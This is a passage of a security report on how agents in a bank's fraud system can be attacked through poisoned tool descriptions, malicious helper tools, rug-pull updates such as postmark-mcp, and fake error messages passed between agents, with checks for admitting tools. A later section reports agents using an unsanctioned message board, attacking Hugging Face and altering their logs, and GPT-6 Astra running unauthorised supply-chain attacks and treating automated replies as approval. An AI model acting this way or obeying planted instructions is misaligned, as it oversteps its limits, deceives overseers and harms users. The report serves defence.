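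### Planting instructions for the model

A malicious tool can place instructions in its replies, much as a fraudster can hide them in a shop's public description. The tool can also place them in its own description, an attack called *tool poisoning*. The model receives this description before it calls any tool.

The supplier of the bank's lookup function could add a rule to the function's description that each request must include the customer's full transaction history, supposedly to improve matching. On the next case, the investigation agent would treat the rule as part of how the tool works and send the history. The supplier could also tell the agent to favour certain merchants or send them messages.

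Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". Invariant Labs sells security tools for agents. The company's researchers connected Cursor, an AI programming assistant, to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description made Cursor read private login keys and send them to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the stolen keys.

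In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious arithmetic tool. The arithmetic tool's description made Cursor send every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The description only had to be in the model's input for this to work, even if Cursor never called the arithmetic tool.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on a larger scale, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each test added a poisoned tool description, and an attack counted as successful if the model then called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases.

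These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but how the attacks worked is more informative. Wang and colleagues found that harmful commands taken from tests of tool outputs almost never worked when placed in a tool description. A successful description also had to state when the action applied and give a plausible reason for it, so that it read like an ordinary operating rule. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their better instruction-following.

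The bank's division of labour offers some protection because the investigation agent can call only the merchant-lookup tool, so a poisoned description cannot make it call the payment tool directly. If all the agents shared one list of tools, the same description could reach the action agent and make it change a payment's recipient. Even with separate lists, a poisoned description can make the investigation agent leak data or write a false recommendation.

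The planted instructions can exploit excessive functionality, such as the messaging function that the bank never switched off. If the instructions lead to a false recommendation instead, excessive autonomy lets the system make a payment based on it. A log of each call's full inputs would show the extra customer data or the unexpected message, while a log of only tool names would show a routine lookup. With either log, the bank could identify the cause only if it had also stored the tool descriptions it loaded.

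Several common limits miss this attack. A filter on tool replies does not check tool descriptions. Blocking calls to a suspicious tool leaves its description in the model's input. Human approval works only if the person can see everything the agent is about to send, and Cursor's users could not.

### Taking or corrupting other tools' data

A malicious tool can also pose as a helper for a legitimate one. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), examines agents that have access to both. In one example, a financial news tool requires a company's stock-market code, such as AAPL for Apple. The agent first calls a malicious tool advertised as converting company names into codes, even when the model could supply the code itself.

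Once the agent uses the helper, the helper can *harvest* data by requiring it as an input. It can also *pollute* data by changing what the honest tool receives or what the agent gets back. In one demonstration, a supposed validator of financial data raised a stock price in the data by 10%.

Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from public repositories for LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents, and tested the 66 they could run without a paid account or complicated setup. Their testing program, Chord, used GPT-4o to design two malicious helpers for each tool, one to run before it and one to run after it. An agent then attempted five different tasks with each helper. The table shows how many tools fell victim to a helper in at least one of the five tasks, in either position.

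| Framework | Tools tested | Agent called the helper | Helper harvested data | Helper polluted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama-Index | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 66 | 50 (75%) | 48 (72%) | 45 (68%) |

Many attacks succeeded more often than the low threshold of one task in five. When the helper was meant to run before the honest tool, the median success rate among tools whose agents called the helper was 100% in both frameworks. Pollution was less consistent, and half of the affected tools were polluted in at least two of the five tasks.

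The 75% figure shows how easily a malicious tool can intercept an honest tool's work once it is in the system. It does not measure how many public tools are malicious or how often attackers get one into a real system. The result also depends on the model. With the helper running first, the LangChain attacks intercepted the work in 75.2% of attempts with GPT-4o but only 25.9% with the smaller Llama-4-Scout. Part of that difference came from Llama-4-Scout making invalid tool calls, not from resistance to the attacks.

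At the bank, the supplier could add a function to its server described as matching customers with merchant records. The investigation agent already has the customer's account history and could send it to the supplier as an ordinary input to that function. The bank might add a second supplier's merchant database to catch false records. But if the agent ran the new results through the first supplier's "validator", that supplier could alter them to hide its false records.

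Excessive functionality is again the main cause, because the agent can reach a helper it doesn't need. The logs would show the call to the helper and its inputs, but both would look relevant to the case. Li and colleagues tested four published defences on ten tools, including a filter that removes unnecessary tools and a detector of prompt injection. With the helper running first, the agent called it in 60% to 77% of attempts, compared with 78% without a defence. Ten tools are too few to rank the defences, but none came close to stopping the attack. Li and colleagues explain that these defences look for text that doesn't fit the task, whereas a helper's description is designed to fit.

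### Changing after approval

The bank might test the lookup tool before approving it, for example by comparing fifty of its records with a company register. This would show only that the tool was accurate that day. Three months later, the supplier could change the code on its server to return false records, without changing the tool's name or input format, and the bank's agents would call it as before. Invariant Labs uses the term "rug pull" for the version of this attack in which a server changes its tool description after approval.

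The best-known case of a tool changing in this way is postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that a developer copied the legitimate code from Postmark's public repository and published it under the same name on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark confirms that it was not involved in the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

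Koi found that the first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents. The model did not malfunction, since each email still went out as requested.

Koi's automated risk engine flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and the company's researchers then found the added line. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm*, an analysis by another security company, points out that the line was not obvious malware. There are legitimate reasons for an email tool to add a blind copy, so a reviewer would have had to check who received it.

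The number of organisations that lost emails through the package is unknown. The often-reported figure of about 300 affected organisations is an estimate that Koi itself calls a "guestimate". The company started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and counted each of those as one organisation. But one organisation can download a package many times, and a download does not show that anyone sent an email with it. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which includes any downloads of the harmless versions.

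The dates also cast doubt on the idea that the attacker patiently built up trust. Koi describes tools that stay legitimate "for months", but The Hacker News dates the package's upload to 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both dates are right, the fifteen harmless versions came out within about two days. The case is good evidence that a harmful update can follow harmless versions, but not that the attacker waited long.

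An update can exploit any of the three root causes, depending on what the tool could already do. The postmark-mcp update exploited excessive permissions, since the package could send each customer's email to any additional address. The conversation between user and agent would have looked normal. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), a security advisory, told users to search their email logs for blind copies to the attacker's domain and to change any passwords sent through the tool. The package stayed on computers where people had already installed it, even after it was removed from npm.

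A single review before approval cannot catch changes made later. Version pinning, which keeps a package at the version the bank reviewed, would have stopped an automatic update to 1.0.16. But it does not prevent a supplier from changing the code on its own server, where the merchant-lookup tool runs.

Some malicious tools can cause harm without an update. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,970 attacks in which a tool behaves plausibly in trial calls and causes harm only when a later request meets a hidden condition. For example, the bank's lookup tool could return inaccurate records only for the attacker's own shop, and only for payments above €5,000, so a test on fifty well-known merchants would find nothing wrong.

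Yan and colleagues also trained models to judge the final request in light of the earlier calls. The best model accepted 4.2% of malicious requests and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones. On a score that penalises both errors, the approach reached 84.2 out of 100 on familiar types of task but only 56.9 on unfamiliar ones. The attacks were constructed for the benchmark, so the results show that hidden conditions are hard to detect, but they don't show that criminals commonly use them.

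### Public cases in finance

The closest financial case comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. OSV's *MAL-2026-10481* (2026) lists version 2.1.6 of the package polymarket-mcp-v2 as malicious and links to a report on the theft of digital wallet keys. A thief with such keys can move money without first deceiving a model.

There seems to be no widely known case of a malicious tool in a fraud detection system. This is weak reassurance, because banks have little reason to publish such losses, and a payment released on a false merchant record would look like an ordinary mistake unless someone checked the record against another source.

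## How one agent's failure becomes another agent's action

Together, the bank's investigation and action agents let a fraudulent merchant reach the money, even though the investigation agent cannot release payments and the action agent never reads merchants' records.

Banks have long divided work between employees to prevent this. One person prepares a payment and another approves it, so a thief has to fool both. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count this separation of duties among the practices that organisations can extend to AI agents. But it only works if the second party examines the case independently. The bank's action agent carries out the conclusion it receives, so a thief only has to fool the investigation agent.

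### The path of a false "all clear"

The table below shows how the false merchant record led the bank to release the €6,400 payment. The same steps would have followed if the tool had returned accurate data but the investigation agent had confused two shops with similar names.

| Component | What it receives | What it passes on | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation agent | The supplier's record | "Established merchant, release recommended" | The record matches the shop's name |
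| Orchestrator | The finding and a risk score of 71 | "Review complete, release the payment" | Every agent has finished its task |
| Action agent | The orchestrator's instruction | A call to the payment tool | The orchestrator assigned the case |
| Payment tool | A call to release the payment | The money | The payment is waiting in the queue and the login is valid |

Every check passes, and each is reasonable on its own. But at each handover, the agents give the claim more authority and pass on less of the evidence. An outside company's claim becomes a recommendation, which the orchestrator turns into an instruction. The instruction omits that the decision rests on one supplier's reply and that the scoring agent rated the payment as risky.

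Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, express the missing check as a formula. A message *x* can properly lead to an action *a* only if two conditions hold:

authorised(x, a) = valid(x) AND allowed(x, a)

A message is *valid* if it meets the communication protocol's rules on identity and format. It is *allowed* to support an action if the sender's role and the task give it that authority. The orchestrator's instruction is valid because it comes from the orchestrator. But the bank never decided whether a single supplier's record is enough to justify a €6,400 release, and no component checks whether it is.

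The action agent is therefore a confused deputy, since it uses the bank's authority on the fraudster's behalf. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988. In a multi-agent system, one confused deputy can create another. Here, the false record misleads the investigation agent, whose finding then misleads the agents after it. Reid and colleagues explain that language models are especially susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent that receives a request from another agent tends to treat it as already approved.

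The action agent needs the release function to do its job, so the bank cannot remove it to stop this. The bank has to narrow the authority that comes with each case, or check the release against evidence that did not pass through the same chain.

### Experiments with malicious web pages

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed how an attacker can exploit this trust. In March 2025 they tested five configurations of open-source multi-agent frameworks: Crew AI, MetaGPT, and AutoGen with three ways of choosing which agent acts next. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, except in Crew AI, where only the two OpenAI models worked.

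In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the agents to a file containing a fake error message. According to the message, the file could be read only by running it as a program. The agent that opened the file reported the error, and the orchestrator tried to solve the problem by having another agent run the file, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

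Triedman and colleagues compared this with two baselines on the same systems. One used prompt injections from earlier research, and in the other, the user directly asked the system to do something malicious. The table shows how often the malicious code ran.

| Configuration | False error message | Earlier prompt injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
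| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

With GPT-4o-mini and agents in a fixed order, the attack worked every time. The plain means of the individual models' rates range from about 49% to 77%. The published averages are lower, but both are far above the rates for the earlier injections.

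GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, yet the false error message succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the configuration. Triedman and colleagues attribute this to the way orchestrators rely on status reports, such as "access denied" or "task complete", to decide which agent to call next. A forged report can therefore redirect the whole system without looking like an attack.

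Warnings also got lost between agents. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the coding agent to run it. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent wrote some instead and added a comment warning against running it, but a third agent ran it. The bank could lose a warning in the same way if the scoring agent attached a note to its score and the orchestrator passed on only the score.

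The experiments did not include a single agent doing the same work, so they can't show how much riskier a team of agents is. They do show that a system can carry out an attack even when its model refuses to do the same thing when asked. The models date from 2024. The success rate depended on the framework and on how the attack was delivered. Attacks that used a malicious file already on the user's computer succeeded in 58% to 77% of runs with AutoGen and Crew AI but only 3% with MetaGPT.

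The bank has no agent that runs code, which rules out this particular attack. But its action agent is in a similar position to the agent that ran the file. The lookup tool might falsely report that automatic verification is unavailable, that staff have already confirmed the merchant by telephone, and that the case should proceed to release.

### How often a local failure changes the outcome

Getting one agent to accept something false does not guarantee a loss, because a later agent may catch it. Liu and colleagues measured acceptance and loss separately in October 2026. They built 975 pairs of tasks, 195 of them in finance. Both tasks in a pair had the same goal, records, roles and tools, but in one a participant misused something it legitimately controlled, such as the description of its own service. The participant had no stolen passwords or special access.

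In one finance task, a coordinating agent must find out whether someone has approved a batch of payments. A malicious service's description is written to make the coordinator choose that service as its source. If the coordinator chooses it, the attack has succeeded locally. A second agent then reads the service's answer and decides whether to prepare the batch for submission or keep it on hold. The attack has a consequence only if it changes this second agent's decision.

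The researchers ran the pairs with three models (MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three protocols that let agents find one another and exchange messages (A2A, ANP and BCS). Local attacks often succeeded in 90% or more of cases. The share of those successes that changed the outcome ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the protocol, the model and the type of attack.

The bank's false "all clear" is in the category Liu and colleagues call *content authority*, in which an agent treats a message as proof of something its sender had no authority to decide. Only 7% to 19% of local successes in this category had consequences with ANP, compared with about 90% with A2A. Later agents stopped attacks by rechecking the task's constraints, refusing to act without verifiable evidence, or writing small programs to test a claim. Some of these checks have limits, since a valid signature proves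 where a message came from but not that anyone approved the payment.

The bank's action agent is probably at the dangerous end of this range because, unlike the agents in the study, it can't inspect files or run checks of its own. It receives only the finding and the orchestrator's instructions, and its only tool holds or releases payments.

Attacks that changed where a message or task went showed the opposite pattern with ANP and BCS. They succeeded locally in only 48% to 67% of cases, but 93% to 100% of those successes had consequences. At the bank, the equivalent would be a case that skips the investigation agent and goes straight to the action agent. Engineers who counted only local successes would rank this attack below a false finding, even though later agents are less likely to stop it.

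Liu and colleagues also tested the Guard, a check on the handovers. It verifies whether each message has the authority for its proposed use, and can restrict or reject the message. The next table shows the Guard's effect on content authority attacks in the finance tasks with MiniMax-M3. "Consequence" means the share of local successes that changed the outcome.

| Protocol | Local success without Guard | Consequence without Guard | Local success with Guard | Consequence with Guard |
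|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 96.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 16.7% |
| ANP | 100.0% | 13.3% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| BCS | 73.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 40.0% |

Across all types of attack on the finance tasks, the Guard cut local success from 86.1% to 53.8% and the share of those successes that had consequences from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough overall risk, which fell from about 56% to 17%, though Liu and colleagues warn that rates averaged separately do not multiply exactly. But the share of task pairs that ran to completion also fell, from about 99.8% to 95.1%.

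These figures need some caution because each row of the table rests on only 15 different task pairs. One A2A category also has a completion rate of 99.7%, which would take more runs than the stated totals include, because one incomplete pair among a protocol's 65 finance pairs would lower its rate by 1.5 percentage points. The same model played the agents and judged some of the outcomes, so the agents and the judge could share errors. The tasks were synthetic and no real payments took place, so the percentages are not estimates of a bank's losses. The study is still good evidence that outcomes depend heavily on what later agents can check.

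### Failures when one organisation runs every agent

Reid and colleagues use the term *singular governance* for a system in which one organisation controls every agent. The example bank fits this description as long as its supplier provides an ordinary lookup tool. If the supplier replaced the tool with its own agent, the bank would exchange messages with an agent it doesn't control.

Full control makes failures easier to fix, but it does not prevent them. One study that Reid and colleagues cite found that poor coordination caused roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems. For instance, agents withheld information or guessed instead of asking. At the bank, the lookup tool might return no complaint data for a new shop, and the investigation agent might write that the shop has no complaints.

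Reid and colleagues recommend *structured handoffs*, in which agents pass named fields in a fixed format instead of free text. The next agent or ordinary software could then detect an empty "complaints" field and stop the case. The format doesn't show whether a number in a field is true, so it helps much more with omissions than with lies.

Errors also build up along a chain. If each of the five handovers between the merchant's text and the money is correct 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is correct in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵). Later agents could correct some of the errors, but Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which later agents corrected only a small fraction. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure.

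One error can also spread to other cases. If the bank's orchestrator saves the finding that a shop is reliable and reuses it for 40 more payments of €6,400, it releases another €256,000 because of a single false record. Correcting the supplier's record would not stop those payments, because none of them would involve a new call to the lookup tool.

The bank might add a second investigation agent and release payments only when both agree. Reid and colleagues call the weakness in this plan *false consensus*. They cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. When the only choices are to hold or release, two wrong answers are always the same, so the bank needs to know how often both agents fail on the same case. If both read the same false record, they could fail together nearly every time.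 Agents that see each other's answers also tend to shift towards the majority answer, so they should answer separately before comparing answers.

Shared files can also spread a false belief among agents. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake. A case note at the bank reading "merchant verified" could mislead later agents in the same way unless it recorded who verified the merchant and how.

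Information can also move between cases that should stay separate. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks, even with explicit privacy instructions. If the bank's orchestrator handled two customers' cases in the same context, one customer's details could end up in the other's file.

After a loss, the bank may struggle to find out which agent caused it. The action agent appears in the last log entry, but it did what the orchestrator told it to. Liu and colleagues tested how well a language model could identify the responsible participant from different records, using a score that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. The average score was 29.7% with the protocols' own logs and 95.5% when the records also linked each message to the agent that used it and to the action that followed.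 For the €6,400 payment, the bank would need a record linking the release to the finding and the finding to the supplier's reply.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments. The Gradient Institute consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, and those that did mostly used simple handovers with one agent active at a time. The example bank's system is therefore more ambitious than most real deployments, and nobody has good data on how often such failures occur in practice.

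### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authorised scope without being attacked. In the largest documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

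Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They looked for ways to pass anyway, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

The goal spread through delegation. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained altered records of the agents' actions. The changes were small, but a bank should not rely on logs that its agents can edit.

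METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

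*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) simulates groups of agents that defraud people on social platforms. Its results concern the criminals a bank may face and don't show whether agents that detect fraud would collude.

On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These were supply chain attacks, which target software that other people will later install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were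 in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The bank's agents could make a similar mistake with each other's messages. If the action agent asks whether it may release a payment and the orchestrator tells it to proceed as it sees fit, the log will appear to show an approval, although no person approved the payment and no rule allowed it.

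AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. No real systems were at risk, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to one set of scenarios without the usual protections and does not predict the rate in ordinary use.

### What cyber tests show about a bank

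*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test that AISI published in December 2026. The researchers instructed models to take control of a well-protected simulated company network, so the test measured whether the models could break in, not whether they would do so without permission. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

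Again, the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had no security team to respond. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

The test matters to a bank mainly because the models found a route into the network that AISI had not planted. A bank that gives an agent general network access or the ability to run code can't assume that the agent will use only the connections in the design diagram. The result is much weaker evidence about an agent whose only tool holds or releases payments, provided that ordinary software enforces this limit.

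None of these tests measured how often an agent wrongly releases a payment. An agent needs no hacking skill to do that, since it already has the credentials. The July incident suggests that the bank faces a more ordinary danger when it gives an agent a task the agent cannot complete properly. Suppose the orchestrator must close every case within ten minutes, but the merchant-lookup service is down. If the orchestrator can only hold or release the payment, it may invent a finding or skip the investigation to meet the deadline. The bank can reduce this pressure by adding a third outcome, "unable to decide", which keeps the payment waiting and sends the case to the fraud team.

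## Choosing tools and admitting them to the system

Removing functions that no agent needs is the easiest limit for the bank to set, because a removed function requires no permissions, checks or approvals. The engineers can start with the inventory, which lists the existing functions.

### Removing tools and functions

OWASP's first three recommendations against excessive agency are to give agents as few tools as possible, to keep the functions in each tool to a minimum, and to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command or fetches any web address. For every tool in its inventory, the bank can check whether the task needs it, whether it contains functions that nobody uses, and whether a narrower tool would do.

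Engineers can test whether the task needs a tool by replaying a few hundred closed cases without it and checking whether any decision changes. This is more reliable than asking the team that installed it, because almost any tool sounds useful in the abstract.

Unused functions are common in tools from outside suppliers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, about 19 per server. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the average number tends to grow from one version to the next. The bank should therefore list the functions it allows, so that anything a supplier adds later stays out until someone approves it. The bank's software must also remove the descriptions of all other functions before the supplier's tool list reaches the model, because refusing calls to those functions would not stop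 tool poisoning.

### Splitting the query tool into three functions

The bank's database query tool is open-ended because it runs any query the retrieval agent writes. In a similar case, where an application writes files through a shell, OWASP advises building a function that only writes files. Similarly, the bank can replace its query tool with three narrower functions.

| Function | What the agent can choose | What it returns |
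|---|---|---|
| Customer profile | Nothing | Account age, home country and usual monthly spending |
| Recent transactions | A number of days, up to 90 | Date, amount and payee of each payment |
| Payee summary | Nothing | How many of the bank's customers have paid this payee, and how many disputed the payment |

None of the functions accepts a name or an account number. The bank's software attaches the case number to each call, and the function uses it to find the customer and the payee. If the agent supplied the case number, injected text could make it look up someone else's case.

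The agent can no longer delete or change a record, list customers, search by name, access an account outside the case or read a passport number. If a merchant's description contains an instruction to export every customer with a large balance, the agent has no function for doing so. The earlier estimate that four hours of misuse would expose 4,000 customers assumed one customer per request, but a single query to the old tool could have returned the whole table. With the new functions, only customers with open cases are at risk, or about 240 people in four hours if the bank opens 60 cases an hour.

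The bank loses some flexibility, because a case that needs two years of history now has to go to the fraud team. If this happens often, the engineers can write a fourth function. They should avoid adding a "custom query" option for rare cases, since that would bring back the old tool.

A function can also allow more than its name suggests. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes live tests of MCP servers on the public internet. One server offered a document search that inserted the caller's text directly into a database query, so a short piece of database code made it return far more than it should. Parameterised queries would have prevented this. Another server had a function that fetched any web address, and its response times suggested that it could reach an internal service that hands out cloud credentials. The fix was to limit the function to a list of approved domains.

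### How often published tools are flawed

The bank can write its own database functions, but it gets merchant data and some other services from outside. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and flagged 11.1% for at least one high-severity weakness. A manual check confirmed only 56% of 294 findings of all severities. After correcting for false alarms in each category, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of the servers had a high-severity weakness. Most of these servers left a network connection open to anyone.

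The scan found no obvious tool poisoning. Padilla's tests flagged 47 of 414 servers for tool poisoning, but that category also includes tool definitions that change during a session, and the counts come from automated signals that Padilla had not calibrated. Neither result is a good estimate of how often attackers poison tools. Together they suggest that carelessness is more common than malice, although an attacker can use a careless supplier's server to reach the bank.

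*Agent skills* can give an agent excessive functionality even when they aren't malicious. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and judged 5.4% to be malicious or suspicious. But 70% had at least one powerful capability, and half could run shell commands. Among the skills with the highest exposure scores, four in five showed no sign of malicious intent. A bank that screens tools only for malice would therefore admit a lot of excessive functionality.

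The 5.4% figure depends on a language model's scores, and about a third of the skills with any threat signal were hacking tools that their authors published openly. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. According to Pandey and colleagues, that study ran only the skills that an earlier scan had flagged as suspicious, so it may have missed some malicious ones.

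### Checks before admission

OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) recommends isolation, secure ways of finding servers and a formal approval process. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) and security vendor CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) give more detailed advice. The table applies seven checks to the ways a malicious tool can harm the bank.

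| Check | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the publisher | Packages from impostors | A genuine supplier that turns hostile or loses control of its server |
| Review the code and description | Visible data theft and planted instructions | False facts in the supplier's data, well-hidden conditions and later changes |
| Fix the version | Changes to installed code after approval | Harm in the approved version and code that the tool downloads while running |
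| Verify the signature | Packages that someone altered after the publisher signed them | Harmful code that the publisher signed |
| Run the tool in isolation | Theft of files and passwords from the bank's computers | Misuse of data the agent sends, false facts and planted instructions |
| Restrict network destinations | Transfers of stolen data to unapproved servers | Theft through an approved server, false facts and planted instructions |
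| Review again after changes | Harmful changes to code or descriptions that the bank can see | Changes inside the supplier's server, including new false facts |

None of these checks reliably stops a tool from returning false facts, so the bank still needs a second source to compare them with.

**Publisher.** The bank should ask the supplier, through a contact it already trusts, whether the package and server address are genuine. This would have exposed postmark-mcp as an impostor. A publisher's clean record is weaker evidence. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub and found attackers republishing the same skill under new author names. Popularity is also a poor guide. Kraishan found no correlation between a server's star count on the code-hosting site GitHub and the number of weaknesses the scanner found.

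Reviewers have to read both a tool's code and its description because, as CrowdStrike points out, code analysis misses attacks in the description. They should be suspicious of descriptions that mention other tools or ask for data the function doesn't need. An author's own list of permissions is little help. Pandey and colleagues found such a list in only 770 of the 6,061 skills where they could read the relevant section, and 59% of the lists understated what the skill could do.

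Automated scanners are a weak substitute for manual review. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that a scanner called mcp-scan detected four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner in its offline mode. The scanner caught 15.9% of the cases with a tampered server and had a false-positive rate of 16.3%. Because it flagged good servers about as often as tampered ones, its flags would not help the bank distinguish them. It had access only to the list of tools, so it missed reworded instructions and changes made only in code.

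Scanners that analyse code can do better at finding accidental flaws. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) combines code analysis with test runs and raised no false alarms on a set of servers with no known flaws of the kind it looks for. It missed types of flaw it did not yet cover, including the database injection that Padilla found.

The review has to include any other software the tool requires. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 607 of 703 malicious skills found in public use (86.3%) presented a harmless task but first required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A reviewer who read only the skill's main task would have missed nearly all of these attacks. The 86.3% share could change quickly, because most of the sample came from a few large campaigns.

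The bank should record a *hash* of each tool's file as well as its version number, because a tool can change while its version number stays the same. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers and found seven tools whose behaviour had changed, although every recorded server version was the same as at the start.

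A tool can download code while running, and a hash of its main package doesn't cover that code. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, lists this as a way to change a tool without updating its package. The bank should reject tools that download code while running. It should also fix the versions of the packages a tool depends on, which few authors do. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with dependencies left at least one version open.

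A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file. If the supplier doesn't sign its packages, the bank can still use the hash to confirm that it is running the copy it reviewed. Neither proves that the code is harmless, since the developer of postmark-mcp could have validly signed the version that copied emails.

The NSA recommends running each tool in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which the operating system blocks access to other files and programs. The bank should also install the package inside the sandbox, because some malicious packages run a script during installation. The NSA also advises filtering outgoing connections so that tools can reach only approved addresses. This would stop a tool from sending stolen passwords to an unknown server, but it would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent its blind copies through the same email service as the genuine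 messages.

To catch changes after approval, the bank can store a hash of each tool's approved description and input format, and have its software block the tool if the hash no longer matches. The software should check the hashes each time it fetches the tool list. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed harmless instructions at installation and replaced them after its second use, so a monthly check would have come too late.

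Based on 89 days of registry data, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) warns against focusing repeat reviews on tools that have changed often, because this misses too many changes to other tools. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and rechecking everything periodically. This can be a lot of work. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, later versions modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The bank also avoids these reviews for every tool it removes at the start.

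### Tools that run on the supplier's server

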